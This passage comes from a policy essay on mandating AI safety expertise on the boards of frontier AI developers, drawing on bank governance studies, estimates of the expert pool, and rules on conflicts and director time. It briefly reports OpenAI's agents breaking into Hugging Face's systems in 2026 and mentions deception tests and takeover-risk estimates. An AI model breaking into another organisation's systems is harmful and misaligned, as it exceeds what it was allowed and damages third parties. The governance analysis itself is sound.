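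In this model, if the directors vote independently, raising the accuracy of all nine from 55% to 59% helps about as much as adding the expert. Raising it to 65% gives the majority an 83% chance of being right. *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that a group with mixed abilities beats a uniform group with the same average, but here the difference is less than half a percentage point. The gain from training everyone is the best argument for keeping the individual test, although it is unclear whether a course would improve anyone's judgement by ten points.

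All the percentages are invented, and the model leaves out much of what boards do. It treats releasing a dangerous AI system and delaying a safe one as equally bad mistakes, although the first may be far worse. It also leaves out discussion, in which an expert might persuade the others with evidence. Braha and de Aguiar found that social influence before a vote can make the majority less accurate, but the voters in their model only copy or oppose each other, without exchanging reasons. A good argument from an expert could influence the decision more than her vote, provided the others know enough to follow it.

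### Is three the right number?

Research on boards often uses three directors with relevant expertise as a threshold. A group at MIT looked for "digitally savvy" directors, who understand how new technology affects a business, at 1,122 US companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Companies with at least three had 38% higher revenue growth and 17% higher profit margins, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Companies with CIOs, tech experts on board see higher revenue growth*.

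MIT CISR's *Digitally Savvy Boards* acknowledges that when the MIT group repeated the study in 2024, its original criteria no longer distinguished between companies. The researchers therefore searched directors' biographies for newer terms, including types of AI. Using the new criteria, Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) found that 26% of boards had at least three savvy directors. Those companies' return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

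This is weak evidence for requiring three experts. The result reappeared only after the researchers changed the criteria, and successful technology companies probably find it easier to recruit such directors. According to MIT Sloan, the companies with savvy boards were also likely larger and more highly valued. Return on equity measures profit, which a board might reduce by stopping a dangerous release.

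Studies of women on boards offer better evidence about what happens in meetings. They draw on the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's 1977 argument, recounted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gender and Board Activeness* (2016), that people from a small minority become symbols of their group and contribute less than they could until they make up about 35% of a team. Later researchers turned this into a rule of at least three women, about a third of most boards. In the Wellesley Centers for Women's *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards*, one director described a lone woman as invisible, two as a "conspiracy" and three as mainstream.

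In *Does the Gender of Directors Matter?*, Schwartz-Ziv tested this using the minutes of 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. When at least three directors of each gender attended, boards were about twice as likely to ask for more information and to take an initiative. The published version, *Gender and Board Activeness*, found that such boards were at least 79% more active in meetings and more likely to replace chief executives who performed badly.

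Colleagues might defer too readily to a lone safety expert, whereas a lone woman director risks being ignored. The Israeli companies were also few and unusual, and Tilbury and Sealy (2024), in *Seen and not heard*, question whether having three women on a board removes the barriers even for them. Still, an AI developer's board should ask for more information when managers present a safety case, and a director can plausibly do this more easily with allies. Two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are safety researchers, which is below both the three-person and 35% thresholds.

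### Committees, staff and auditors

A company could put its experts on a committee and let the committee decide, so that colleagues who know less could not outvote them. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97% of the time, as in the table. But the other directors may stop paying attention to safety, so the basic knowledge in the individual test still matters. A committee need not consist only of experts. Heller Search, a recruitment firm, describes technology committees of perhaps three directors who bring in the company's head of IT or someone from outside the board.

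Generalists could also hire expert advisers. If the whole board follows an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the model gives the same 90% as it does for an expert director. Unlike with directors, a board can easily hire several advisers with different specialities, replace them as the technology changes, and ask two of them to review the same safety case separately.

But the adviser has to answer to the board. If managers choose her, pay her and decide what she sees, the directors are only getting the managers' opinion through her. An adviser also has no vote, and the board can leave her out of the meeting where it decides. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know of any dedicated staff for its SSC.

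Internal audit, a more permanent arrangement, is a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He places it in the "three lines" model common in finance. In this model, the people who build the product manage its risks, specialists in areas such as compliance support and challenge them, and internal audit checks both groups without doing either job.

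Internal auditors at an AI developer might examine whether the people who tested its last model had enough time, whether managers changed the pass mark after seeing the results, and whether anyone fixed the problems the tests revealed. A director could tell from their report if something had gone wrong, without repeating any tests.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though none of them concerns AI developers. He also warns that internal audit slows the company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. An AI developer would therefore still have to find auditors who understand AI safety, but it could recruit people who don't want to be directors or lack the standing for the role.

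If a company has to choose, staff and auditors seem a better investment than a single expert director, because they can work on the subject full time and give the board several kinds of expertise. But someone on the board has to select them, notice when a report leaves out the difficult question, and protect them when managers object. One expert director could do much of this, and that work would probably matter more than her single vote on a nine-member board.

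## Can mandated expertise make oversight worse?

An expert on the board can also do harm. The other directors may stop asking questions once the expert joins, the expert may share the outlook of the company being overseen, and at some banks financial experts seem to have gone along with risks that turned out badly. These objections apply even to experts a company chose freely. Two others apply mainly to legal requirements. Companies appoint whoever fits the wording, and the wording may exclude people who disagree with most of their field. Nobody seems to have shown that a legal mandate for experts made a board's oversight worse.

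### Ticking the box

An expertise requirement can encourage credentialism, which means treating a formal qualification as proof of competence. The rule has to rely on things an outsider can check, such as a job title or a certificate, so a company under pressure looks for a director who has them. Good judgement is harder to check and may count for less in the choice.

A company can report more expertise on its board without appointing anyone new, as many did with cybersecurity. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, studied the tables of skills that large American companies publish about their directors. S&P 500 companies listed 200 directors as having cybersecurity expertise in 2019 and 723 in 2022. Of the 570 new entries, only 199 were directors who had joined the board since 2019. Another 348 appeared because the company had added a cybersecurity row to its table, and 23 were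 directors who ticked a box they had previously left blank. Only 275 of the 723 had a biography that described them as a cybersecurity expert. Three directors of TE Connectivity, a maker of electrical connectors, had qualified by attending a training programme.

No law required any of this, since the SEC never adopted its cybersecurity proposal. Investor pressure seems to have been enough, and a mandate would presumably add to it. According to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026), 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. A rule could raise that figure within a year even if no board changed its members.

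Companies that do recruit experts may compromise on other qualities. People who choose directors told Shapira and Nili that they worried about specialists who know one subject and have never run a business or sat on a board. Such a director may contribute little to most board discussions and may not know how to turn a technical doubt into a decision.

Credentials still carry some information. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) describes a study that used only CVs to score the directors of 29 large German banks, giving each director a point for each of 14 facts about their education and their financial and management experience. Banks whose boards scored higher lost less in the 2007–08 crisis. However, many of the low-scoring banks belonged to the state, and political interference could explain both the weak boards and the losses.

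Germany has required bank boards to have the necessary knowledge since 2009, and its supervisor, BaFin, can object to candidates. When Hau and colleagues scored the 17 surviving banks again in 2023, most boards had improved only slightly, and the gap between strong and weak boards was still very large. BaFin had rejected very few people, which they attribute to a vague standard. The German rule therefore looks ineffective rather than harmful.

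More detailed disclosure would help a little. The skills table of DTE Energy, an American utility, rates skills on four levels, from limited knowledge to technical expertise, instead of using a single checkbox. An AI developer could go further and state which safety tests each of its experts had designed or reviewed.

Shapira and Nili would generally rather improve disclosure than mandate experts. They find intervention easier to justify for financial experts than for cybersecurity experts, because managers may not want directors who can catch them cheating but already want protection from hackers. AI safety seems closer to the financial case, because an expert could delay a profitable release, so managers have less reason to recruit one voluntarily. Shapira and Nili also think expertise is more likely to help when it concerns the business's main hazard, as aircraft safety does at Boeing.

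### Experts from the industry they oversee

Capture happens when overseers come to share the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at a frontier developer, or at an organisation that needs a developer's permission to test its models. They may have friends at the developer or own shares in it. They may also want a job there later, which gives them a reason not to make enemies at the company.

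Managers can also influence who oversees them. The letter that OpenAI's staff sent to the board in November 2023 asked for two new independent directors and named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Senior executives also signed it. Within days OpenAI announced that Taylor would chair the new board. Executives had asked for the person who now leads the board that oversees them, though this doesn't show that he is lenient. An expertise rule would not stop executives from asking for a friendly expert.

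AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under the *FRONTIER Act* and similar schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the outside organisations that certify them, giving those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. Directors have a similar conflict of interest, because the company pays their fees and they often need its support to be reappointed.

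No study appears to measure capture on the boards of AI developers, and the nearest evidence comes from American local banks. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik studied directors who had spent most of their careers in banking. They report in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016) that among 1,307 banks between 1996 and 2012, the share of bankers on the board was not clearly related to whether a bank survived. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

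Almandoz and Tilcsik suggest that experienced bankers were overconfident and set in their ways, and that other directors deferred to them. One chief executive told them that bankers tend to "reach for loans a little bit more" than other directors. The finding is a correlation, and banks already heading for trouble may have recruited more bankers, but it is still a warning for frontier AI developers, which grow quickly, compete fiercely and sell a product that nobody fully understands. But the closest equivalent of a banker on a bank's board is a technology executive, and a university safety researcher may have much less sympathy for the industry.

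The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a fixed gap between working for a company and overseeing it, in either order. American law, for example, bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave their agency.

A rule that directors must not have worked for the developer in the three years before joining its board would still have let OpenAI appoint Paul Christiano, who left its staff in 2021. But if the rule covered work at any frontier developer, it would exclude many of the people who know the latest methods, and their knowledge might be badly out of date by the time they became eligible.

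A cooling-off period after directors leave the board looks better than one before they join. If a director could not work for any frontier developer for two years after leaving, she would have less to gain from pleasing one, and boards could still recruit people with recent experience. Some researchers would refuse the seat on those terms unless the company paid them during those two years. A director who spent ten years at AI companies may also sincerely think that they handle risk well, and a cooling-off period can't change that belief.

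Terms that cannot be renewed would remove the worry about reappointment. Members of the ECB's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term. At most Delaware companies, however, shareholders can dismiss a director before the term ends, so a fixed term would need extra protection, such as the two-thirds vote required to remove Meta's privacy directors. A director who can't stay will start thinking about her next job sooner, so a single term would work best with a cooling-off period. Boards would go through scarce experts faster, but they would also replace directors whose knowledge was out of date.

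### When the other directors stop asking

Suppose a safety researcher tells the board that a test for deception was sound. A former banker on the board has noticed that managers changed the pass mark after seeing the results, but he says nothing because he assumes the researcher has already considered this. The board misses a useful question that he could have asked without knowing anything about AI.

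Psychologists call the tendency to give too much weight to an apparent expert's opinion authority bias. Several of the people Shapira and Nili interviewed raised the problem without prompting, usually when discussing cybersecurity. They feared that once an expert joined the board, the other directors would learn less about the subject and challenge less of what they heard. Shapira and Nili also cite a management professor's view that Enron's directors missed the company's fraud partly because they deferred to their financially sophisticated colleagues. These are opinions, and they don't show how often boards become complacent.

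*Why do some organizations' boards fail?* (Couchoux, 2024) found that some directors of Canadian public companies did not feel like experts, despite their credentials, and deferred to colleagues who seemed to know more. Couchoux interviewed 21 audit committee members, 14 of them accountants, according to Sprott School of Business' *Navigating knowledge and ignorance in the boardroom*. Some checked the figures closely, some worried mainly about whether shareholders would find the accounts clear, and others left accounting questions alone and concentrated on the company's plans. All of them worked under the same financial literacy rule, so compliance with it is a poor predictor of what a director will do in a meeting.

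One reply is that directors without an expert will defer to managers instead. Deferring to an independent expert is better if she is good, as in the voting model of a nine-member board. Shapira and Nili are less reassured, because directors may trust a colleague more than they would trust an executive or a consultant, and so check even less. But they also see an advantage in having the expert on the board, because a director can raise the subject at every meeting, whereas the board may neglect it once a consultant's contract ends.

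Complacency among the other directors is a reason to change how board meetings work, not to keep experts off the board. The chair could ask the generalists for their doubts about a safety case before the expert speaks. Appointing two experts who often disagree would also make it harder for the other directors to stop paying attention. A legal mandate might make complacency slightly worse than a voluntary appointment would, since the other directors could justify deferring to the expert by saying that the law gave that person the role.

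### Did financial experts make banks take more risk?

Some evidence supports Wishnick's objection that the Fed's risk experts come from a profession that helps companies take profitable risks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it.

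An earlier version, Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. About three-quarters were commercial banks. The researchers counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked or had worked at a financial institution, in finance at another kind of company, as a professor of finance or a related subject, or as a professional investor. About a quarter of independent directors qualified, and more than a fifth of the institutions had no such expert.

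In the 2010 version, institutions with more experts had more volatile share prices before the crisis. Among large commercial banks, those with more experts also had lower capital ratios, meaning a thinner cushion of shareholders' money to absorb losses. Expertise was not clearly linked to how much a bank had lent against property, even though banks with more property lending had much worse results in the crisis.

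In 2006, share prices rose more at institutions with more experts on their boards. Over the next two years the average share price fell by about 40%. It fell roughly five percentage points further where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between institutions. Once Minton and colleagues controlled for each bank's loans, deposits and mortgage investments, this gap remained only among the larger half of the sample. In that half, returns were about four to five percentage points lower where the proportion of experts was ten percentage points higher.

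The study doesn't establish that experts caused the risk-taking. Boards changed too little over the period for the researchers to compare the same bank before and after it gained experts, so they compared different banks. A bank that already wanted to take risks may have recruited people who understood complicated investments. The 2014 article rules out the possibility that a powerful chief executive picked experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy, but the bank's shareholders or existing directors could also have wanted to take those risks. The researchers also accept that such banks might have done even worse without their experts.

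In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues suggested two ways experts might have increased risk, but tested neither. Experts may have recognized that shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet while others bear part of the losses, and so encouraged risk out of duty to shareholders. Or they may have been too comfortable with complex investments because they were familiar with them.

Other researchers disagree about whether board expertise makes banks safer or riskier. Fernandes and Fich (2009) studied 398 American banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, failed less often and needed less bailout money. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that German cooperative banks with more expertise on their boards took more risk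 and performed no better, and doubted that a mandate would help.

| Study | Banks | What counted as expertise | What more expertise went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | US institutions with over $1 billion in assets, 2003–08 | Work in finance, investing or teaching finance | More risk before the crisis, worse returns during it |
| Fernandes and Fich | 398 US banks, 2006–07 | Years of banking experience | Better returns and fewer failures in the crisis |
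| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–09 | Financial expertise | More risk, no better performance |
| Hau and colleagues | 29 large German banks, 2007–08 | Education, financial and management experience | Smaller losses |
| Almandoz and Tilcsik | 1,307 US banks, 1996–2012 | A career mainly in banking | No difference overall, more failures under uncertainty |

The studies may disagree partly because they define expertise differently. Only 12% of the experts in the Minton study were commercial bankers, while more than a third came from other financial companies. A hedge fund manager and a retired loan officer both know finance, but they may judge risk very differently.

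In AI, too, a wide definition of expertise that admitted technology founders and venture capitalists could fill a board with people who understand the product and want to release it quickly. A definition based on experience testing models for danger would be less likely to do so, although a safety researcher can also grow comfortable with a risk she has studied for years. None of the five studies tested a legal mandate, and directors chosen to satisfy one might behave differently from those a bank chose because it liked their views.

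### Whom the definition leaves out

A legal definition of AI safety expertise would probably favour some opinions about AI, even if nobody intended it to. The narrow definition, for example, requires experience testing frontier models. Most people who choose that work presumably think the danger is serious enough to test for and manageable enough for tests to help.

That definition would probably exclude Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology and doubts forecasts of imminent catastrophe. It would probably also exclude Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, who thinks that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their disagreement reflects a wider split among AI experts, whom Field's survey divided into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees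 it as an uncontrollable agent.

Excluding people with fixed opinions has some advantages, because a director who would approve every release, or reject every one, tells the board little about any particular model. But such directors could ask questions that people with moderate views might neglect. Someone sceptical of AI risk might ask whether a frightening test result is relevant to how people use the model, and a pessimist might ask what the company would do about a model that could defeat all its tests.

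Even without a mandate, companies may avoid experts who would challenge them. But a mandate is worse in that it could give every developer the same blind spot, which legislators might take years to correct. It would also let whoever writes or applies the definition of expertise keep political opponents off boards.

Broadening the definition of expertise would let dissenters in, but it would also let in almost anyone else the company wanted and bring back box-ticking. A better rule could define one or two seats narrowly and leave the others open. However, Shapira and Nili cite research in which boards with more varied skills did not perform better, plausibly because their members had too little in common to communicate well. A rule also can't make a company fill the open seats with people who disagree with its experts. The board could get some of the benefit of dissent more cheaply by paying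 a well-known critic to write an attack on each major safety case and requiring its own experts to answer it.

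## Are there enough independent AI safety experts to fill the seats?

There are probably enough independent AI safety experts to give each frontier developer one, but not three. About 600 people did technical AI safety research full-time in 2025. A third of them worked for developers or organisations that test developers' models, and most of the others were too junior to sit on a board. A rule that allowed no ties would arguably have excluded both safety researchers on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

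### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety research, at 67 organisations, and about 500 more in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, respectively.

These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's website, staff LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon is missing from the list. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The technical field was growing by about 21% a year, which would bring it to around 770 people by now, although most newcomers are junior.

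A headcount can also overstate the number of qualified experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that there are around 5,000 researchers at top AI companies. But it cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with very expensive computing power to build a frontier model.

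### From 604 researchers to about ten

Suppose a rule reserved three seats for technical safety experts at each of six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, xAI and one more, such as Microsoft. Those 18 seats would need 18 different people, because American antitrust law generally stops anyone from being a director of two competing companies.

The first two subtractions below use McAleese's figures. The last three rest on guesses, because nobody seems to have collected the data.

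| Whom the rule or circumstances would remove | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 604 |
| Staff of Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5) | 90 | 514 |
| Staff of evaluators: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) and Redwood Research (10) | 110 | 404 |
| People with shares in a developer or funding from one (guess: a quarter) | 101 | 303 |
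| People too junior for a board (guess: nine in ten) | 273 | 30 |
| People who would refuse, or whom the company could not appoint (guess: two in three) | 20 | 10 |

The guess about seniority has a little support. The list includes fifteen university groups, most named after the professor in charge, with 126 people in total. So about one person in eight leads a group, and not every group leader would make a good director.

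The guess about how many would be willing to serve has no such support. Some researchers think nobody should help these companies. Others would have to leave a job they prefer. An American developer could hardly appoint the researchers on the list who work in Beijing.

Ten experts are enough for one seat at each developer, with four to spare, but not for three. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

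| Change | Experts available for 18 seats |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The field is twice as large as McAleese counted | 20 |
| The rule also accepts governance and policy experts | 19 |
| The rule accepts evaluators' staff | 13 |
| Nobody has disqualifying shares or funding | 13 |
| Three-quarters have disqualifying shares or funding | 3 |
| One in five is senior enough | 20 |
| One in twenty is senior enough | 5 |
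| Half would accept and be acceptable | 15 |

Only three of these changes produce enough people for all 18 seats, with almost nobody left over. Companies would then have no real choice of candidates and would struggle to replace directors who left. If directors stayed for three years on average, the six companies would need six new experts every year.

### Who pays the experts

How many experts a rule on shares and funding would exclude depends on how far back it traces the money. Developers directly pay few outside researchers. But much of the field depends on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main backer, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna,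 and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Another large funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

It would be harsh to disqualify a researcher because her employer's donor owns part of Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient also paid for some of the closest outside scrutiny of a developer so far. It gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

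The ties are likely to become closer, though. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Many of its employees also plan to donate, and some of that money will probably go to AI safety groups. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from the companies. Transformer found no published policy on donations from developers' staff at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If Anthropic's listing goes ahead, the most pessimistic row of the table could become fairly realistic under a rule that counts indirect funding as a tie.

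A sensible rule would therefore disqualify a director who owns shares in a developer, or draws a salary from one, until she gives them up. A grant from a foundation whose donor holds shares would only need to be disclosed. Former employees can sometimes sell their shares before joining a board, as in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth.

### Paul Christiano's two jobs

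Paul Christiano is clearly an AI safety expert, but he would fail a strict test of independence. He used to work for OpenAI, and the nonprofit he founded after leaving set up the evaluation team that later became METR. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. Kolter might fail too, because his security company, Gray Swan AI, has tested developers' models.

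OpenAI and the government dealt with Christiano's conflict of interest by having him recuse himself from some of his work at CAISI. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026, it added in a footnote that he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Including other companies' models makes sense, because a harsh verdict on a rival's model could help OpenAI.

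But the government has lost one of its best evaluators for that work. According to McAleese, CAISI had only about ten people in 2025, and Berger says that government AI safety institutes in the US and Britain have struggled to keep staff. If 18 experts joined boards on similar terms, that would take more than half of the roughly 30 senior researchers without ties estimated above. Those people could still do other research, but the public would have fewer experts who could evaluate the companies from outside.

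Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano had joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation, which is the better authority, describes him as only an observer on the company's board. A rule on expert seats would have to specify whether observers count.

Christiano used to work at OpenAI, but he has still been critical in public as a director. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he said on a podcast in November that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and stressed that he was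 speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. These statements don't show what he says in meetings or whether anyone follows his advice, but a rule against former employees would have excluded an unusually outspoken director.

### Holden Karnofsky's family tie

A director can also lose their independence after joining. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when his organisation gave OpenAI $30 million. He and another director oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Fan and Nguyen recount that he resigned in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother Dario.

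Karnofsky was right to resign from OpenAI's board. Recusing himself would not have worked, because nearly everything the board discussed would have interested a competitor. He now works at Anthropic, where, according to Transformer, he led the development of its latest safety policy.

Other directors have also left OpenAI's board over conflicts of interest. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. OpenAI gave a similar reason for Elon Musk's departure in 2018, although journalists reported that he had tried to take over the organisation and failed. A small board can easily lose its expertise this way. If a rule required three experts and one left because of a conflict, the company would need time to find a replacement. The draft EU guidelines allow banks some leeway of this kind after a sudden departure.

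The field is also small enough that a new director may know the person they replace. Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, had worked at Open Philanthropy. That job didn't make her less independent of OpenAI, but a company might fill three seats with people who have shared an employer, a funder and a set of assumptions.

### Pay and liability

Pay is unlikely to keep experts off boards. Large American companies typically pay an outside director a little over $300,000 a year. That is generous for a professor or a nonprofit researcher, though a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times as much. Even paying all 18 experts $1 million each would cost the six companies only $3 million apiece, which is trivial for businesses that spend billions on computing.

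The form of payment matters more. Companies usually pay directors more than half their fees in shares, to align their interests with shareholders' interests. An expert chosen partly because she had no stake in the company would acquire one in her first year, and its value might fall if she voted to delay a model. Paying her in cash would avoid this, though $1 million a year would give a researcher on a university salary a strong reason to want reappointment.

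Candidates may worry more about lawsuits than they need to. Delaware allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Companies also usually cover directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Boeing's directors avoided paying for their settlement this way. In a 2006 paper, the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid with their own money.

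AI could somewhat increase directors' risk of personal liability. An accident that harmed very large numbers of people might produce claims far larger than any insurance policy would cover, although most victims would probably sue the company rather than its directors. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause to exclude AI-related claims from directors' policies. An expert also faces more risk than a generalist, because a Delaware court may treat her knowledge as a reason to hold her liable, and a safe harbour like the SEC's would not prevent that. Lawmakers could instead require the developer to insure its expert directors adequately.

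Damage to a director's reputation is harder to insure against. A safety researcher who approves a model that later causes a disaster may never work in the field again, and one who blocks a harmless model may find that no other company wants her. Some good candidates will refuse a seat for that reason, whatever the pay.

### Widening the pool

Universities are the most obvious place to look. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers, 14 of whom work at universities and none at a frontier developer. They include people who study AI policy and the social effects of AI as well as people who test models. But some are early in their careers, and an academic post doesn't rule out ties to developers. David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, previously led a team at Anthropic. Academics may also rely on developers for research money or access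 to models.

Former officials could also fill some seats. McAleese counted about 135 people at the British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office. Those who leave will know how to question a developer's evidence, and will have done so without working for it. They would need a cooling-off period before joining a board. Appointing too many of them could also worsen the institutes' staffing problems.

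Engineers and safety managers from nuclear power, aviation and chemicals could add far more candidates than either group. They would not meet a narrow definition of AI safety expertise, but few have ties to AI developers, and many have told a powerful boss that a plant was not ready to start. If each developer needed one AI safety researcher and two people from hazardous industries, the number of researchers needed would fall from 18 to six, fewer than the estimated ten available. That seems a better use of scarce experts than putting three researchers on each board, and it would give each board a wider range of knowledge.

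Training can increase the supply of experts, but slowly. MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers, has supported only several hundred people since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). The paper explores whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers for AI safety work, using CVs and a multi-day work trial to look for capable people. Consultants might relieve a staff shortage fairly quickly, but they would need years to gain the standing a director needs. Some would also have ties to AI developers, because large consultancies such as Accenture are business partners of OpenAI and Anthropic.

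It would probably be quicker to teach AI safety to experienced directors, or boardroom skills to senior researchers. A public list of candidates, as Fan and Nguyen suggest, would make both groups easier to find but no larger. Lawmakers could also phase in the requirement, starting with one expert seat at each developer and adding a second after three years. That would give universities and training programmes time to respond, and show whether qualified people accept the seats before a company breaks the law by failing to fill them.

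## Can part-time directors keep up with a frontier AI developer?

Part-time directors probably can't keep up with a frontier AI developer without full-time staff of their own. An expert who accepts a board seat will usually keep her main job, and a director of a large company typically spends about five hours a week on board work. European banking law limits how many boards a bank director may join, but even directors of OpenAI and Anthropic who run other large companies would appear to meet that limit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has shown that part-time directors can delay a model. It is still unclear whether the committee's members knew of the warning signs before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

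### How much time directors spend

Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors in the late 2010s put the work of an American public company director at about 250 hours a year, including reading and travel. The figure may well be higher now. Boards of S&P 500 companies meet seven or eight times a year.

Bank directors other than the chair seem to spend about as long. After the 2008 crisis, the British government asked David Walker, a former banker, to review how banks were run. In his 2009 report, he recommended that non-executive directors of major banks spend 30 to 36 days a year on the role (240 to 288 hours), and that the chair spend about two-thirds of the working week on it.

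The ECB does not appear to set a minimum number of days for bank directors. A candidate declares how much time each of her posts takes, and the bank states how much time it expects the new role to take. The ECB can then compare her declaration with those of directors at similar banks, which it studied in a 2019 report. She must also have time in reserve for a crisis. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on promises from candidates who want the job.

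### Counting directorships the European way

EU law also limits how many directorships a director of a significant bank may hold. The limit is either one executive and two non-executive directorships or four non-executive ones, including the seat at the bank. Posts within the same corporate group count as one. Posts at organisations without mainly commercial aims, such as charities, do not count, though the ECB still considers the time they take. A supervisor can allow one extra non-executive post.

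The table applies this count to four directors of AI developers. Any company boards they sit on that are not listed would add to their totals.

| Director | Other main post | Seat at the AI developer | EU count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Both OpenAI boards | 1 executive, 1 non-executive |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Both OpenAI boards | 1 executive, 1 non-executive |
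| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Anthropic | 1 executive, 1 non-executive |
| Zico Kolter | Professor, and co-founder of Gray Swan AI | OpenAI Foundation only | At most 2 non-executive |

Taylor, Vince and Narasimhan could each join another company's board and still comply. The limit targets people who hold many directorships and does little about a director with one very demanding job. If Vince gave OpenAI 30 days a year, he would spend about one working day in eight on it, on top of running a large bank. He could also have to respond in both roles at once, for instance if an AI model attacked the financial system.

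The count is particularly unhelpful for the SSC, whose members probably have more to read than OpenAI's other directors. It might not include a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, because the Foundation is a charity. It also doesn't reflect the work of serving on two boards with different duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards in late October 2026.

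There is some evidence that busy directors are worse at overseeing managers. In a 2006 paper, the economists Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found that large American companies were less profitable, and less likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly, when most of their outside directors held three or more board seats. Struggling companies might have attracted such directors, but a 2018 study by Roie Hauser dealt with much of this problem by looking at directors who lost a seat because a merger had abolished one of their boards. Profits rose at the other companies they served.

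The evidence is mixed. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in 2013 that busy directors were good for newly listed companies, which tend to need advice and contacts. All three studies measured financial results. A director with more time might use it to stop a profitable release, and that would not have counted as a success in any of them.

### What the SSC has done with its time

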